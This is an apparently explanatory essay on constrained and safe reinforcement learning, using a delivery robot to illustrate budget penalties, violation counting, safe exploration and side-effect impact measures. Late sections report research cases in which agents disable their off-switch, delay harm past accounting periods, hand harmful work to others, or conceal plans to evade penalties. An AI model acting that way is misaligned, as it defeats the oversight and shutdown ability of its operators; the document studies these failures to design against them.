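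### What discourages harm after the limit is broken?

If a second breakage puts the robot over its budget of 1.25, whether it has any reason to avoid a third depends on how the designer charges for harm. Here are four possibilities:

| Charge | For the second breakage | For the third | Best speed after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 if the run exceeds its budget | 30 | 0 | fast |
| n at every step over budget, in place of reward | n at each remaining step | 0 | no difference |
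| 20 for every breakage | 20 | 20 | careful |
| 20 for each unit over budget | 15 | 20 | careful |

A penalty that depends only on whether the run exceeded its budget does not discourage further harm once the budget is exceeded. With the single penalty of 30, the robot makes careful deliveries until something breaks and fast ones afterwards. Over the last six deliveries it breaks 0.41 things on average instead of 0.30, and once it is over budget it breaks things four times as often. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a bridge-maintenance system that applies a fixed penalty whenever spending exceeds the annual budget, so the penalty gives no further reason to limit spending in a year that is already over budget.

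The constant penalty that Sootla and colleagues use in Sauté RL has a similar flaw. Once the agent goes over budget, it stays over budget and receives the same penalty in place of its reward, however much more harm it does. Fast deliveries no longer earn it anything either, so training gives it no reason to learn to deliver quickly or carefully. If the agent can end the run early, the penalty also rewards it for doing so, however harmful the means.

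A designer can fix this by adding a penalty for each further unit of harm. The robot no longer gets any reward for deliveries, so any positive penalty makes careful deliveries better than fast ones. If it still got its normal reward, the penalty would have to exceed 13.3 per breakage.

### Learning which conditions are feasible

An agent could avoid some shortages by recognising before it starts that conditions are too difficult. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) studies this for safety limits that apply at every moment. One example is a car that must keep its grip in all weather. At high speed in an extreme snowstorm, no policy can prevent a skid. If the designer trains the car for the worst case, every policy scores equally badly and the car learns nothing about milder weather.

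Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, searches for the largest set of conditions in which a single policy stays safe. When nothing is random, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a failure doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of recent runs and conditions that some earlier policy has solved. Suppose the solved conditions have weight α in the mixture, and a particular solved condition appears equally often in both sources. The ideal classifier then gives that condition a probability of at least α of being feasible, even if the current policy always fails there. An infeasible condition never produces a safe run, so the ideal classifier gives it a probability of zero.

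The method then trains more on conditions that the classifier marks as infeasible, in case they can be solved, and on solved conditions where the current policy does badly. On difficult starting conditions in simulated robot tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover from a gap between two platforms. The method eventually drew a third of its samples from the gap and learned to stay safe there, while a competing method did not. Coverage fell significantly without the extra exploration.

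These tests count a condition as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods solved it, so the safety rates don't account for feasible conditions that every method missed. The method also has no task reward to balance against safety, and it assumes that nothing is random. When outcomes are random, a single clean run is weak evidence that a limit on the average can be met. The delivery robot's six careful deliveries break nothing in about 74% of runs, but their expected cost of 0.30 is still over the remaining budget of 0.25.

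### When stopping is not safe

Stopping guarantees that the agent stays within its remaining budget only if inaction causes no harm. If each refusal causes harm r, perhaps because food in the parcel may spoil, refusing all six deliveries causes 6r of harm. This fits the remaining 0.25 only if r is at most about 0.042. If r is 0.1, refusing everything causes 0.6 of harm, twice as much as delivering everything carefully.

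A car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane, and on ice even braking may cause a skid. A surgeon who stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had never begun. Stopping safely in these cases takes a sequence of actions, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder or closing the wound, and the agent has to keep enough budget in reserve to cover the risks of those actions. In some states no reserve is enough, because every available action, including doing nothing, is too harmful.

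Stopping can also look safe only because the designer left a harm out of the cost. If the cost counts only breakages, a robot that doesn't deliver medicine incurs no cost, even if a patient is harmed by going without it.

### Error budgets in online services

Companies that run online services already use a rule for exhausted budgets. They set a target for reliability, called a service-level objective, and treat the permitted failures as an error budget. In an example from Google, given in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a target of 99.9% that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them. If the service has exceeded this budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

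The freeze removes a large source of harm, since changes cause roughly 70% of outages according to Thurgood, but it keeps the service running. Shutting the service down would itself fail every user, so the freeze resembles careful delivery more than refusal. Google Cloud (2018) nevertheless calls a freeze a drastic last resort, and suggests alternatives such as agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability. It also describes a policy with earlier stages, in which automated alerts come first and the reliability engineers then ask the developers for help, blocking releases only if the 30-day budget is exhausted and nobody has found the cause. Real Python's *error budget* describes a version of the four-week rule as widely copied, and notes that other teams respond earlier, based on how fast errors are using up the budget.

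Unlike the robot's budget, an error budget refills as old errors drop out of the four-week window. Suppose a service normally has 500 errors in four weeks and an outage adds 800. The total stays at about 1,300 until the outage is four weeks old, and then the freeze ends. Enough new errors during the freeze will prolong it, so the team still has a reason to prevent them.

Under Thurgood's policy, the response also depends on what caused the errors. A team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but it may continue to develop new features if a company-wide network failure did. Disputes about the calculation or the response go to the chief technology officer.

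A person can help the robot in a similar way, because they may know things the model leaves out, such as whether the six parcels contain medicine or leaflets. The robot must be able to wait safely for an answer, and the person must sometimes refuse. If the person restored the budget to 1.25 after every breakage, a fast delivery would always fit, and the robot would make all ten deliveries fast and break two things on average.

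## How much harm is done while the agent is still learning?

Suppose nobody knows how often the delivery robot breaks things at each speed, and the robot has to find out by delivering real parcels. Each breakage does real harm, even if the robot later discards the policy that caused it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that an agent can avoid this harm by training in an accurate simulator, but that robots and self-driving cars rarely have one.

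Most guarantees for constrained learning apply to the final policy or to an average over training, so they don't limit the harm done on a particular day. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policies their algorithm returns from the policies it runs to collect data, which act at random with probability k⁻ᵖ in round k. Over K rounds, the total violation of the returned policies is at most of order K^(1/2 + p), so exploring more often (a smaller p) tightens this bound. But running the exploratory policies adds a term of order K^(1 − p). At p = 0, this term is proportional to K, so the bound allows harm to continue at the same rate forever. The bound for the policies the agent actually runs is smallest at p = 1/4, where it is of order K^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the returned policies at p = 0.

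### Counting violations with and without cancellation

Researchers usually divide training into episodes, which are runs of the same length. For the robot, an episode is one day. Let πₖ be the policy the agent uses in episode k. Violation with cancellation is

max(0, Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d)),

and violation without cancellation is

Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d).

The first adds up the differences from the budget and then replaces a negative total with zero, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The second replaces each negative difference with zero before adding. Here are four days of training with a budget of 1.25:

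| Day | Fast deliveries | Expected breakages | Difference from budget | Counted without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.7 | −0.30, counted as 0 | 1.20 |

Cancellation also makes the robot's regret look smaller. The best policy within the budget would earn 80 over the four days, and the robot earns 76, so its regret is 4. But it earned more than 20 on the first and third days only by exceeding the budget. If the extra reward from those days cannot offset the shortfall on the other two, its regret is 20.

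If the robot alternated between all-fast and all-careful days, as it does under the simple primal-dual loop, violation with cancellation would never exceed 0.75, but violation without cancellation would rise by 0.75 every two days. Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, object to cancellation because a self-driving car can't make up for earlier crashes by driving with extra care later.

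Both measures use the expected cost of each day's policy, so breakages due to bad luck add nothing to either total.

### A multiplier with two settings

Without cancellation, an algorithm has to stop the policy from swinging, or at least make the swings die out. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* achieved this with a regularised primal-dual method, but its bounds on regret and violation grow as K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bounds are about 72 times as large. Stradi and colleagues reduced the growth to √K, which lowers that factor to 10. An earlier method by Efroni and colleagues had reached the same rate, but it had to solve linear programs over occupancy measures, which is slow.

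After each episode, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm deliberately underestimates the current policy's harm by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the observed harm. If this estimate is still over budget, the algorithm sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ζ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the margin of strict feasibility. Otherwise it sets the multiplier to zero. The formula assumes rewards of at most 1 per step, so for the robot, which earns up to 3 per delivery, the high setting is 3 × 11/0.75 = 44. This is more than three times the critical value of 13.3.

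The penalised reward therefore changes abruptly from one episode to the next, so Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, which may change in any way. The proof, however, assumes that the costs come from a fixed distribution and that there are finitely many states and actions. The algorithm also needs to know ζ. The average violation per episode falls towards zero, but the bound on the total violation keeps growing.

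### Tightening the limit

A learner whose cost estimates are accurate to within Δ can stay within the budget d by aiming for d − Δ.

This works only if some policy meets the smaller budget, which is why the method needs strict feasibility. Suppose a safe policy's expected harm is ζ below the real budget d. If the agent follows this policy with probability Δ/ζ and otherwise follows the best policy for the real budget, its expected harm is at most d − Δ. With a Δ of 0.15, the robot follows the all-careful policy one day in five, which lowers its average reward from 20 to 18.

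*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent that knows a strictly safe policy at the start can, with high probability, keep violation at zero throughout training, with regret of order √K over K episodes. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, a primal-dual method can keep the total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts.

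### How much data zero violation takes

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives the number of episodes that an agent needs if it learns by acting. With S states, A actions and an accuracy of ε, the numbers are, up to constants and logarithms,

SAH³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε, and

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not.

The ratio of the two is (H/ζ)². With ten deliveries and a budget of 1.25, the ratio is about 178. With a budget of 0.6, ζ is 0.1 and the ratio is 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, and a problem as simple as the robot's would need far less data. The theorem assumes a single limit, known rewards and costs, and a known ζ. It guarantees zero violation only for the policy returned at the end, and the paper counts violation during training with cancellation.

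Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same dependence for limits on the long-run average cost. They need about

SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²)

samples, where B limits the expected time before the agent settles into states it will keep revisiting, and W limits how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. If a violation of ε is acceptable, the factor 1/ζ² disappears. They also construct problems for which no algorithm can avoid this factor under a strict limit.

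Their algorithm tightens the limit by εζ/32. If ε and ζ are both 0.1, on a scale where the cost per step is at most 1, the margin is only about 0.0003, so the estimates must be very precise. The theorem assumes that the designer knows ζ and the bounds B and W, that the variance of future rewards and costs is not too large, and that a simulator can supply transitions from any state. Because the data come from a simulator, collecting them does no harm in the world. But the policy the algorithm returns draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever, so a particular robot may permanently exceed the permitted rate even though the average over draws is within the limit.

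### A margin that shrinks over time

When the agent learns in the world, a fixed margin is wasteful because its estimates improve. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, start with a large margin and let it shrink. Earlier methods of this kind only made sure that the sum of the margins covered the sum of the errors, so a large error in one episode could still cause a violation. Zuo and colleagues instead compare the two episode by episode. They prove that the violation in episode k is at most

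max(0, eₖ − Δₖ),

where Δₖ is the margin and eₖ combines three errors: the policy's distance from its current target, mistakes in the estimated environment, and the bias from regularisation. The slowest of these errors shrinks roughly as k^(−1/6), so they make the margin shrink at that rate too, with a large enough constant to cover it. From some episode onwards, the margin covers the whole error and the violation is exactly zero. The total violation without cancellation therefore stays nearly constant as training continues. The agent pays for this in reward, because the margins add up to about K^(5/6), and the regret grows at the same rate.

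The constant can be very large. In the early episodes the margin may exceed ζ, so that no policy meets the tightened limit, and the proof assumes the worst possible violation. The bound on the number of these episodes includes H^9, which is a billion for a ten-delivery day. A margin that shrinks as k^(−1/6) also needs 64 times as many episodes to halve.

Zuo and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too cautious. Their method kept violation near zero, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated and their total violation kept rising. When the limit was fixed, their method had slightly higher regret than the better of the other two. The results suggest that a small shrinking margin is useful, but the experiments didn't test the margin for which the theorem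 holds. The method must be given ζ, but it doesn't need to know a safe policy.

### When no policy is known to be safe

To avoid violations from the first episode onward, an agent can run only policies that would be safe in every environment consistent with its data. At first there may be no such policy, even if many policies are safe in the true environment.

Suppose the robot knows only that a delivery breaks at most one thing. Ten deliveries might then break ten things, so the robot can't be sure that any policy meets the budget of 1.25. The designer, however, knows that making every delivery carefully is safe, and the robot starts with that policy. To judge other policies, it takes the observed breakage rate at each speed and adds two standard errors. If the observed rates match the true ones, the set of policies it can trust grows like this:

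| Experience | Highest plausible rate, careful | Highest plausible rate, fast | Fast deliveries allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | no policy passes |
| 10 careful days | 0.094 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 300 more days at 0.35 fast deliveries a day | 0.058 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| Exact rates known | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 |

After ten careful days, the robot can try a fast delivery about one day in three, even if it assumes that every fast delivery breaks something. Those trials show that fast deliveries are safer than that, so it can make more of them.

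The margin determines how long the robot must rely on the designer's assurance. With a budget of 1.25, the all-careful policy passes the robot's own test after about 34 deliveries. With a budget of 0.6, it takes about 1,900, because the estimate must be 7.5 times as precise. With a budget of 0.5, the policy never passes, because the estimate always includes some allowance for error.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm for problems with very many states. They assume that transition probabilities, rewards and harms are linear in a known list of features of each state and action. In each episode, the algorithm combines a high estimate of reward with a high estimate of harm, using a multiplier to set the weight on harm. It searches for the smallest multiplier that produces a policy whose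 high estimate of harm is within budget. If even the largest multiplier fails, it runs the known safe policy and collects more data.

They prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the expected budget. The number of episodes that fall back on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K and is proportional to 1/ζ², so going from a thousand episodes to a million roughly doubles the bound. The regret is of order √K/ζ, and whether the factor 1/ζ is necessary was still open in 2025. The theorem assumes linearity, a single limit, known reward and cost functions, and a known safe policy with a positive margin.

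### Where the safe set stops growing

Yang, Zheng and Li study how the safe set grows when limits apply at every moment and the environment has no randomness. Their agent starts with a rough model that lists every possible result of each action, and it takes only actions that are safe for every result on the list. The data it collects rule out some of the listed results, which makes more actions provably safe, and the agent can then collect data on those. Yang and colleagues prove that the safe set never shrinks and that the process ends at an equilibrium, where no data from inside the set can reduce the uncertainty outside it enough for the set to grow.

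The set can grow only if what happens inside it gives information about what happens outside it. A robot that has braked safely at speeds of 1 and 2 learns something about a speed of 3 only if it can assume that braking distance changes smoothly with speed. Without that assumption, it must never try the higher speed. In experiments on classic control tasks, the method reached the equilibrium within a few rounds and caused no violations.

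### What a safe starting policy asks of the designer

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the environment. They require the designer to supply an initial model, a bound on its error, and a policy that stays below the budget by a positive margin in every environment the bound allows. The model can come from recorded data or a simulator, as long as the error bound covers the difference between the model and the real world.

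Suppose a simulator estimates the robot's breakage rate on careful deliveries at 4%. If that estimate is accurate to within 2 percentage points, ten careful deliveries break at most 0.6 things on average, which is comfortably within the budget. If the error could be 9 points, they might break 1.3 on average, and the designer has no certified starting policy. The true rate is 5% in both cases. A designer can always produce a starting policy on paper by claiming more accuracy than the simulator has, but the guarantee is then worthless.

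A cautious error bound also makes the computation harder. Vignola and colleagues draw many possible environments at random and look for a policy that meets a tightened limit in all of them. This protects the agent if at least one draw is close to the real environment. For a system with four state variables, their formula requires at least 14,000 draws for 99% confidence if the error bound is 2 (in the units of their model), and about 300 million if it is 3. They found that far fewer draws were enough in simulation and on a real robot, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

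The designer doesn't always need to know the margin in advance. Kitamura and colleagues note that the agent can estimate it by running the safe policy for a while. But the policy must already be safe, because the agent runs this test in the real world. It must also stay safe, and the all-careful policy would stop being safe if the floors became wet.

### Costs that change without warning

In the adversarial setting, the cost function may change arbitrarily between episodes. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can then guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, if regret is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight that meets the limit on average. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that this holds even with a single state.

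A variant of the robot example shows why. The robot is allowed to break an average of one thing a day over 200 days. It earns 10 and breaks one thing on a careful day, and earns 30 and breaks two on a fast day. After day 100, the company might lay carpet, so that nothing breaks at either speed. If it does, going fast every day would have met the limit and earned 6,000. Otherwise, the robot can meet the limit only by being careful every day.

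During the first 100 days, the robot can't tell whether the carpet will arrive. If it goes fast on x of those days and the carpet never arrives, it ends up at least x breakages over the limit, because a careful day only just meets the limit. If the carpet does arrive, the robot falls short of the best reward by at least 20(100 − x). Either x or 100 − x is at least 50, so the robot risks either at least 50 breakages over the limit or a reward loss of at least 1,000. Doubling the length of the example doubles both figures. This count already lets days under the limit offset days over it, so a stricter count would not help.

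According to *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), this result is the main reason most research assumes that costs come from a fixed distribution. Adversarial rewards are less of an obstacle because the agent can still learn which policies are safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies adversarial rewards with costs from a fixed distribution, and also starts from a known policy with a positive margin.

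When the costs are adversarial, the agent can still keep violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes if it accepts a weaker reward guarantee. Some algorithms guarantee a fraction of order ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ measures the margin by which some policy meets the limits. At ρ = 0.1, the fraction is about 9%. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies the single-state case, says that such algorithms typically achieve regret and violation of order √K when the costs come from a fixed distribution.

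## How can an agent's side effects be counted against a budget?

The delivery robot's budget limits only breakages, because its cost function records nothing else. Scratching a floor, blocking a wheelchair ramp or waking a baby adds no cost, so the robot can do these things any number of times and stay within budget. Better algorithms don't fix this, because they take the cost function as given.

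A designer who thinks of scratched floors can add them to the cost function, but cannot foresee every kind of damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can penalise that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. These are side effects, changes that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

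They therefore suggest measuring change itself, so that the designer could penalise it or give the agent a limited "budget" of impact. They leave open how to define impact, and show that some obvious definitions fail. One candidate is empowerment, which measures in bits how much control an agent has over its future. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

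### Constraint or penalty?

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so adding a constraint only moves the problem from one to the other. They reply that agents can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that costs carry over to new tasks more easily than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

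In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a constraint, because a constraint that forbids all irreversible change would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. With a suitable penalty, the agent would break the eggs but walk around a vase. Their objection to constraints applies mainly to a budget of zero. A larger budget would let the agent make the omelette, but the agent could use the same allowance to break a vase.

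The penalty needs the right weight, however. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each test environment and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure outside the laboratory could use it as the reward instead of adding a penalty.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues count the options an agent destroys. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise the largest achievable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. The relative reachability measure compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

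d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)),

where the sum runs over all |S| states y. It is the average loss of reachability.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the ability to achieve goals instead. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

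Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |.

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), divides this penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and subtracts λ times the result from the ordinary reward. The weight λ is fixed, but the scaled penalty could also serve as the cost c(s, a) in a CMDP, since it depends only on the current state and action.

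Both measures can count equal harms unequally. Suppose a shelf holds ten vases that the robot can break but not mend. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are 1,024 possible states. The robot can reach all of them at first, and each breakage halves the number it can still reach. The table compares each action with doing nothing. Its values assume that γ is close to 1, that attainable rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the average over the auxiliary goals is not scaled further.

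| Breakage | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one goal per vase | Attainable utility, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Fifth | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Tenth | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| All ten | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.499 |

Under relative reachability, the first vase uses up half of a budget of 1, but the robot can then break the other nine without exceeding it. The last column assumes auxiliary rewards that give each state a random value between 0 and 1. The best of m such values averages m/(m + 1), so losing half of 1,024 options lowers the average by about 0.001, while losing one of the last two lowers it by about 0.17. Only the measure in the middle column counts every vase equally, but it requires the designer to list the vases, which these measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

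### An allowance measured in paperclips

Turner's original proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, included an explicit budget. Since nobody knows what a penalty of 0.3 means, the proposal defines a unit of impact as the penalty for a small reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. The designer then allows the agent N units. A plan is worth

u − Σ Penalty / (N × Unit),

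where u is the plan's ordinary utility, between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the plan's actions. Doing nothing carries no penalty and is worth at least zero. The agent therefore never chooses a plan whose impact exceeds N units, because that plan would be worth less than zero.

In one example from the proposal, an agent gains a utility of 1 by spilling paint on a floor, but the spill prevents it from achieving one of four auxiliary goals, which gives a penalty of 0.25. If N is 1 and the unit is 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5, so the plan is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the agent spills the paint. If the unit were 0.2, the plan would be worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and the agent would do nothing. An agent could reduce its scaled penalties by making the reference action more harmful, which raises the unit, so the proposal adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action expected to raise it.

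The formula must also account for past impact. Otherwise, an agent whose plans kept failing could start each new one with a full allowance and do harm indefinitely. The proposal therefore subtracts past impact from the value of every plan except doing nothing, much as Sauté RL tracks the remaining budget.

No one can tell in advance which plans a given N permits, so the proposal recommends starting with a very small N, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent is useful. It acknowledges that people may be tempted to keep raising N to get more output. The procedure also assumes that the agent's behaviour changes gradually with N, but a small increase could suddenly permit a much larger plan, just as raising the delivery robot's hard budget from 0.99 to 1 increases the best reward from zero to 13.4.

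### Gridworld experiments and later work

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated floors divided into squares. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, four of them from earlier studies, each with a typical side effect, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards by default, but found that five rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour, even though none of them described the side effect. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal.

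In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the crate task, an agent without a penalty took the short route and pushed the box into the corner. With either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, it took the longer, safe route. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction. It would also give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

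These tests show that the measures can work in environments small enough for a computer to list every state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical in larger environments because it compares all pairs of states. SafeLife, a benchmark from 2019, offered more complex environments for studying side effects.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by allowing any scoring function in place of the auxiliary Q-values and by adjusting the penalty weight during operation instead of fixing it in advance. The adjustment resembles the update of a Lagrange multiplier and comes with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations. The guarantee makes the weight easier to choose, but it does not limit the total number of violations, since a 1% rate allows a hundred violations in ten thousand decisions.

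### What counts as having done nothing?

Every measure of impact compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Suppose customers break an average of 0.3 pieces of their own crockery during a round of deliveries. If those breakages count against the robot's budget of 1.25, only 0.95 is left for the breakages it causes, and it can make three fast deliveries instead of five. It could make the other two if it prevented the customers' breakages by keeping them away from their own crockery.

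Krakovna and colleagues saw this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, even though doing so earned no task reward.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customers' breakages no longer count, because they would have happened anyway. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, every step with an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

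The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it off incurs no penalty. In the tests, relative reachability and attainable utility performed well with this baseline.

Measuring side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

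A company could also compare the agent with a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy meant this as a standard of performance, but a company could measure harm in the same way. If a human courier would break an average of 0.3 things on the same round, only 0.2 of the all-careful robot's 0.5 expected breakages would count against the budget. That is reasonable if the robot replaces the courier, but not if nobody would otherwise have made the deliveries.

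### Refunds for repairs

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that later actions can't reduce the penalty an agent has accumulated under the proposed measure, because each penalty is an absolute value and adding absolute values never lowers the total. The agent therefore can't offset one harm with another act, but it also gets no credit for undoing harm it caused.

Suppose the robot learns to mend vases, mending takes five steps, and γ is 0.99. Breaking a vase then lowers the attainable value of an intact one only from 1 to 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, because the robot could still repair it. The penalty is about a twentieth of the penalty for breaking a vase it can't mend, whether or not it ever does the repair. If it does, AUP adds the same penalty again, because each step of mending changes what the robot could achieve compared with waiting. AUP therefore penalizes the robot twice as much for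 breaking and mending a vase as for breaking it and leaving it broken.

If only losses of ability counted, the repair would incur no penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) takes this approach, using the stepwise baseline and averaging only the negative changes. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well, because an agent that expects people to switch it off can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues observed this problem in a test with the inaction baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch and agents penalised for any change did not. However, penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

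A designer who cares about the vase itself, rather than the agent's options, can count broken vases directly against the budget and decide separately whether repairing one restores the budget it used.

### Harm that arrives late

An agent may put a vase on a conveyor belt and then do nothing. The vase is still intact one step later, so comparing the next states shows no harm. When the vase breaks, the stepwise baseline already includes it on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty then either.

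Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch before it shuts down. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appears to change little and the penalty is only 1. Comparing the result with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. The version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment failed this test.

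The remedy is to simulate two futures and compare them. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing for some time. In the other, it does nothing from the start of the step. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a fixed later time, so they miss any effects that appear after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving later steps less weight. Both methods need a model that predicts the consequences, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. A real agent would count the harm it predicts against its budget, so errors in its model would make that count inaccurate.

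Any accounting period also gives the agent an incentive to delay harm until the period ends. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which suggests a period of 100 years, lists this among the ways an agent could evade its penalty. Another is to take early steps that make a later impact look smaller. The paper proposes to counter both by penalising any action that does not advance the agent's stated goal, but acknowledges that this rule may be too strict.

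### Adding up different kinds of harm

Counting different side effects against one budget requires a common unit. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the agent has any unsafe interaction. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, touching a fragile object therefore counts the same as entering a dangerous area, and doing both in the same step counts once. This suits a benchmark, but a hospital robot would need to assign a higher cost to injuring a patient than to breaking a cup.

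The designer can weight the harms, for example by counting an injury as 10,000 broken cups, but this brings back the exchange rate that separate limits were meant to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much each reachable state matters. The designer can also set a separate budget for each kind of harm, including zero for some, but these limits may conflict.

Irreversibility is an imperfect substitute for weights. An agent can estimate it without knowing what people value, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions earlier work in which agents learned to do so from the order of observations. Ray and colleagues object that avoiding everything irreversible rules out good actions along with bad ones. An agent that avoided only irreversible effects could also cause temporary harm, such as an hour of severe pain.

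### Whose harm is it?

The suggestion by Chong and colleagues to limit only the harms an agent can affect is hard to apply when several agents act. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma in which an agent has a reason to restrain other people if it is held responsible for everyone's effects, and a reason to get others to do its harmful work if it is held responsible only for its own. For example, if the delivery robot is held responsible only for the parcels it drops itself, it can avoid responsibility by handing every parcel to a careless porter.

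Comparing the world with and without the robot's action fixes that case, because handing over the parcels raises expected breakages no matter who drops them. But people's reactions to the robot's actions then also count against its budget. This gives an agent a reason to conceal its plans, a problem acknowledged in the proposal.

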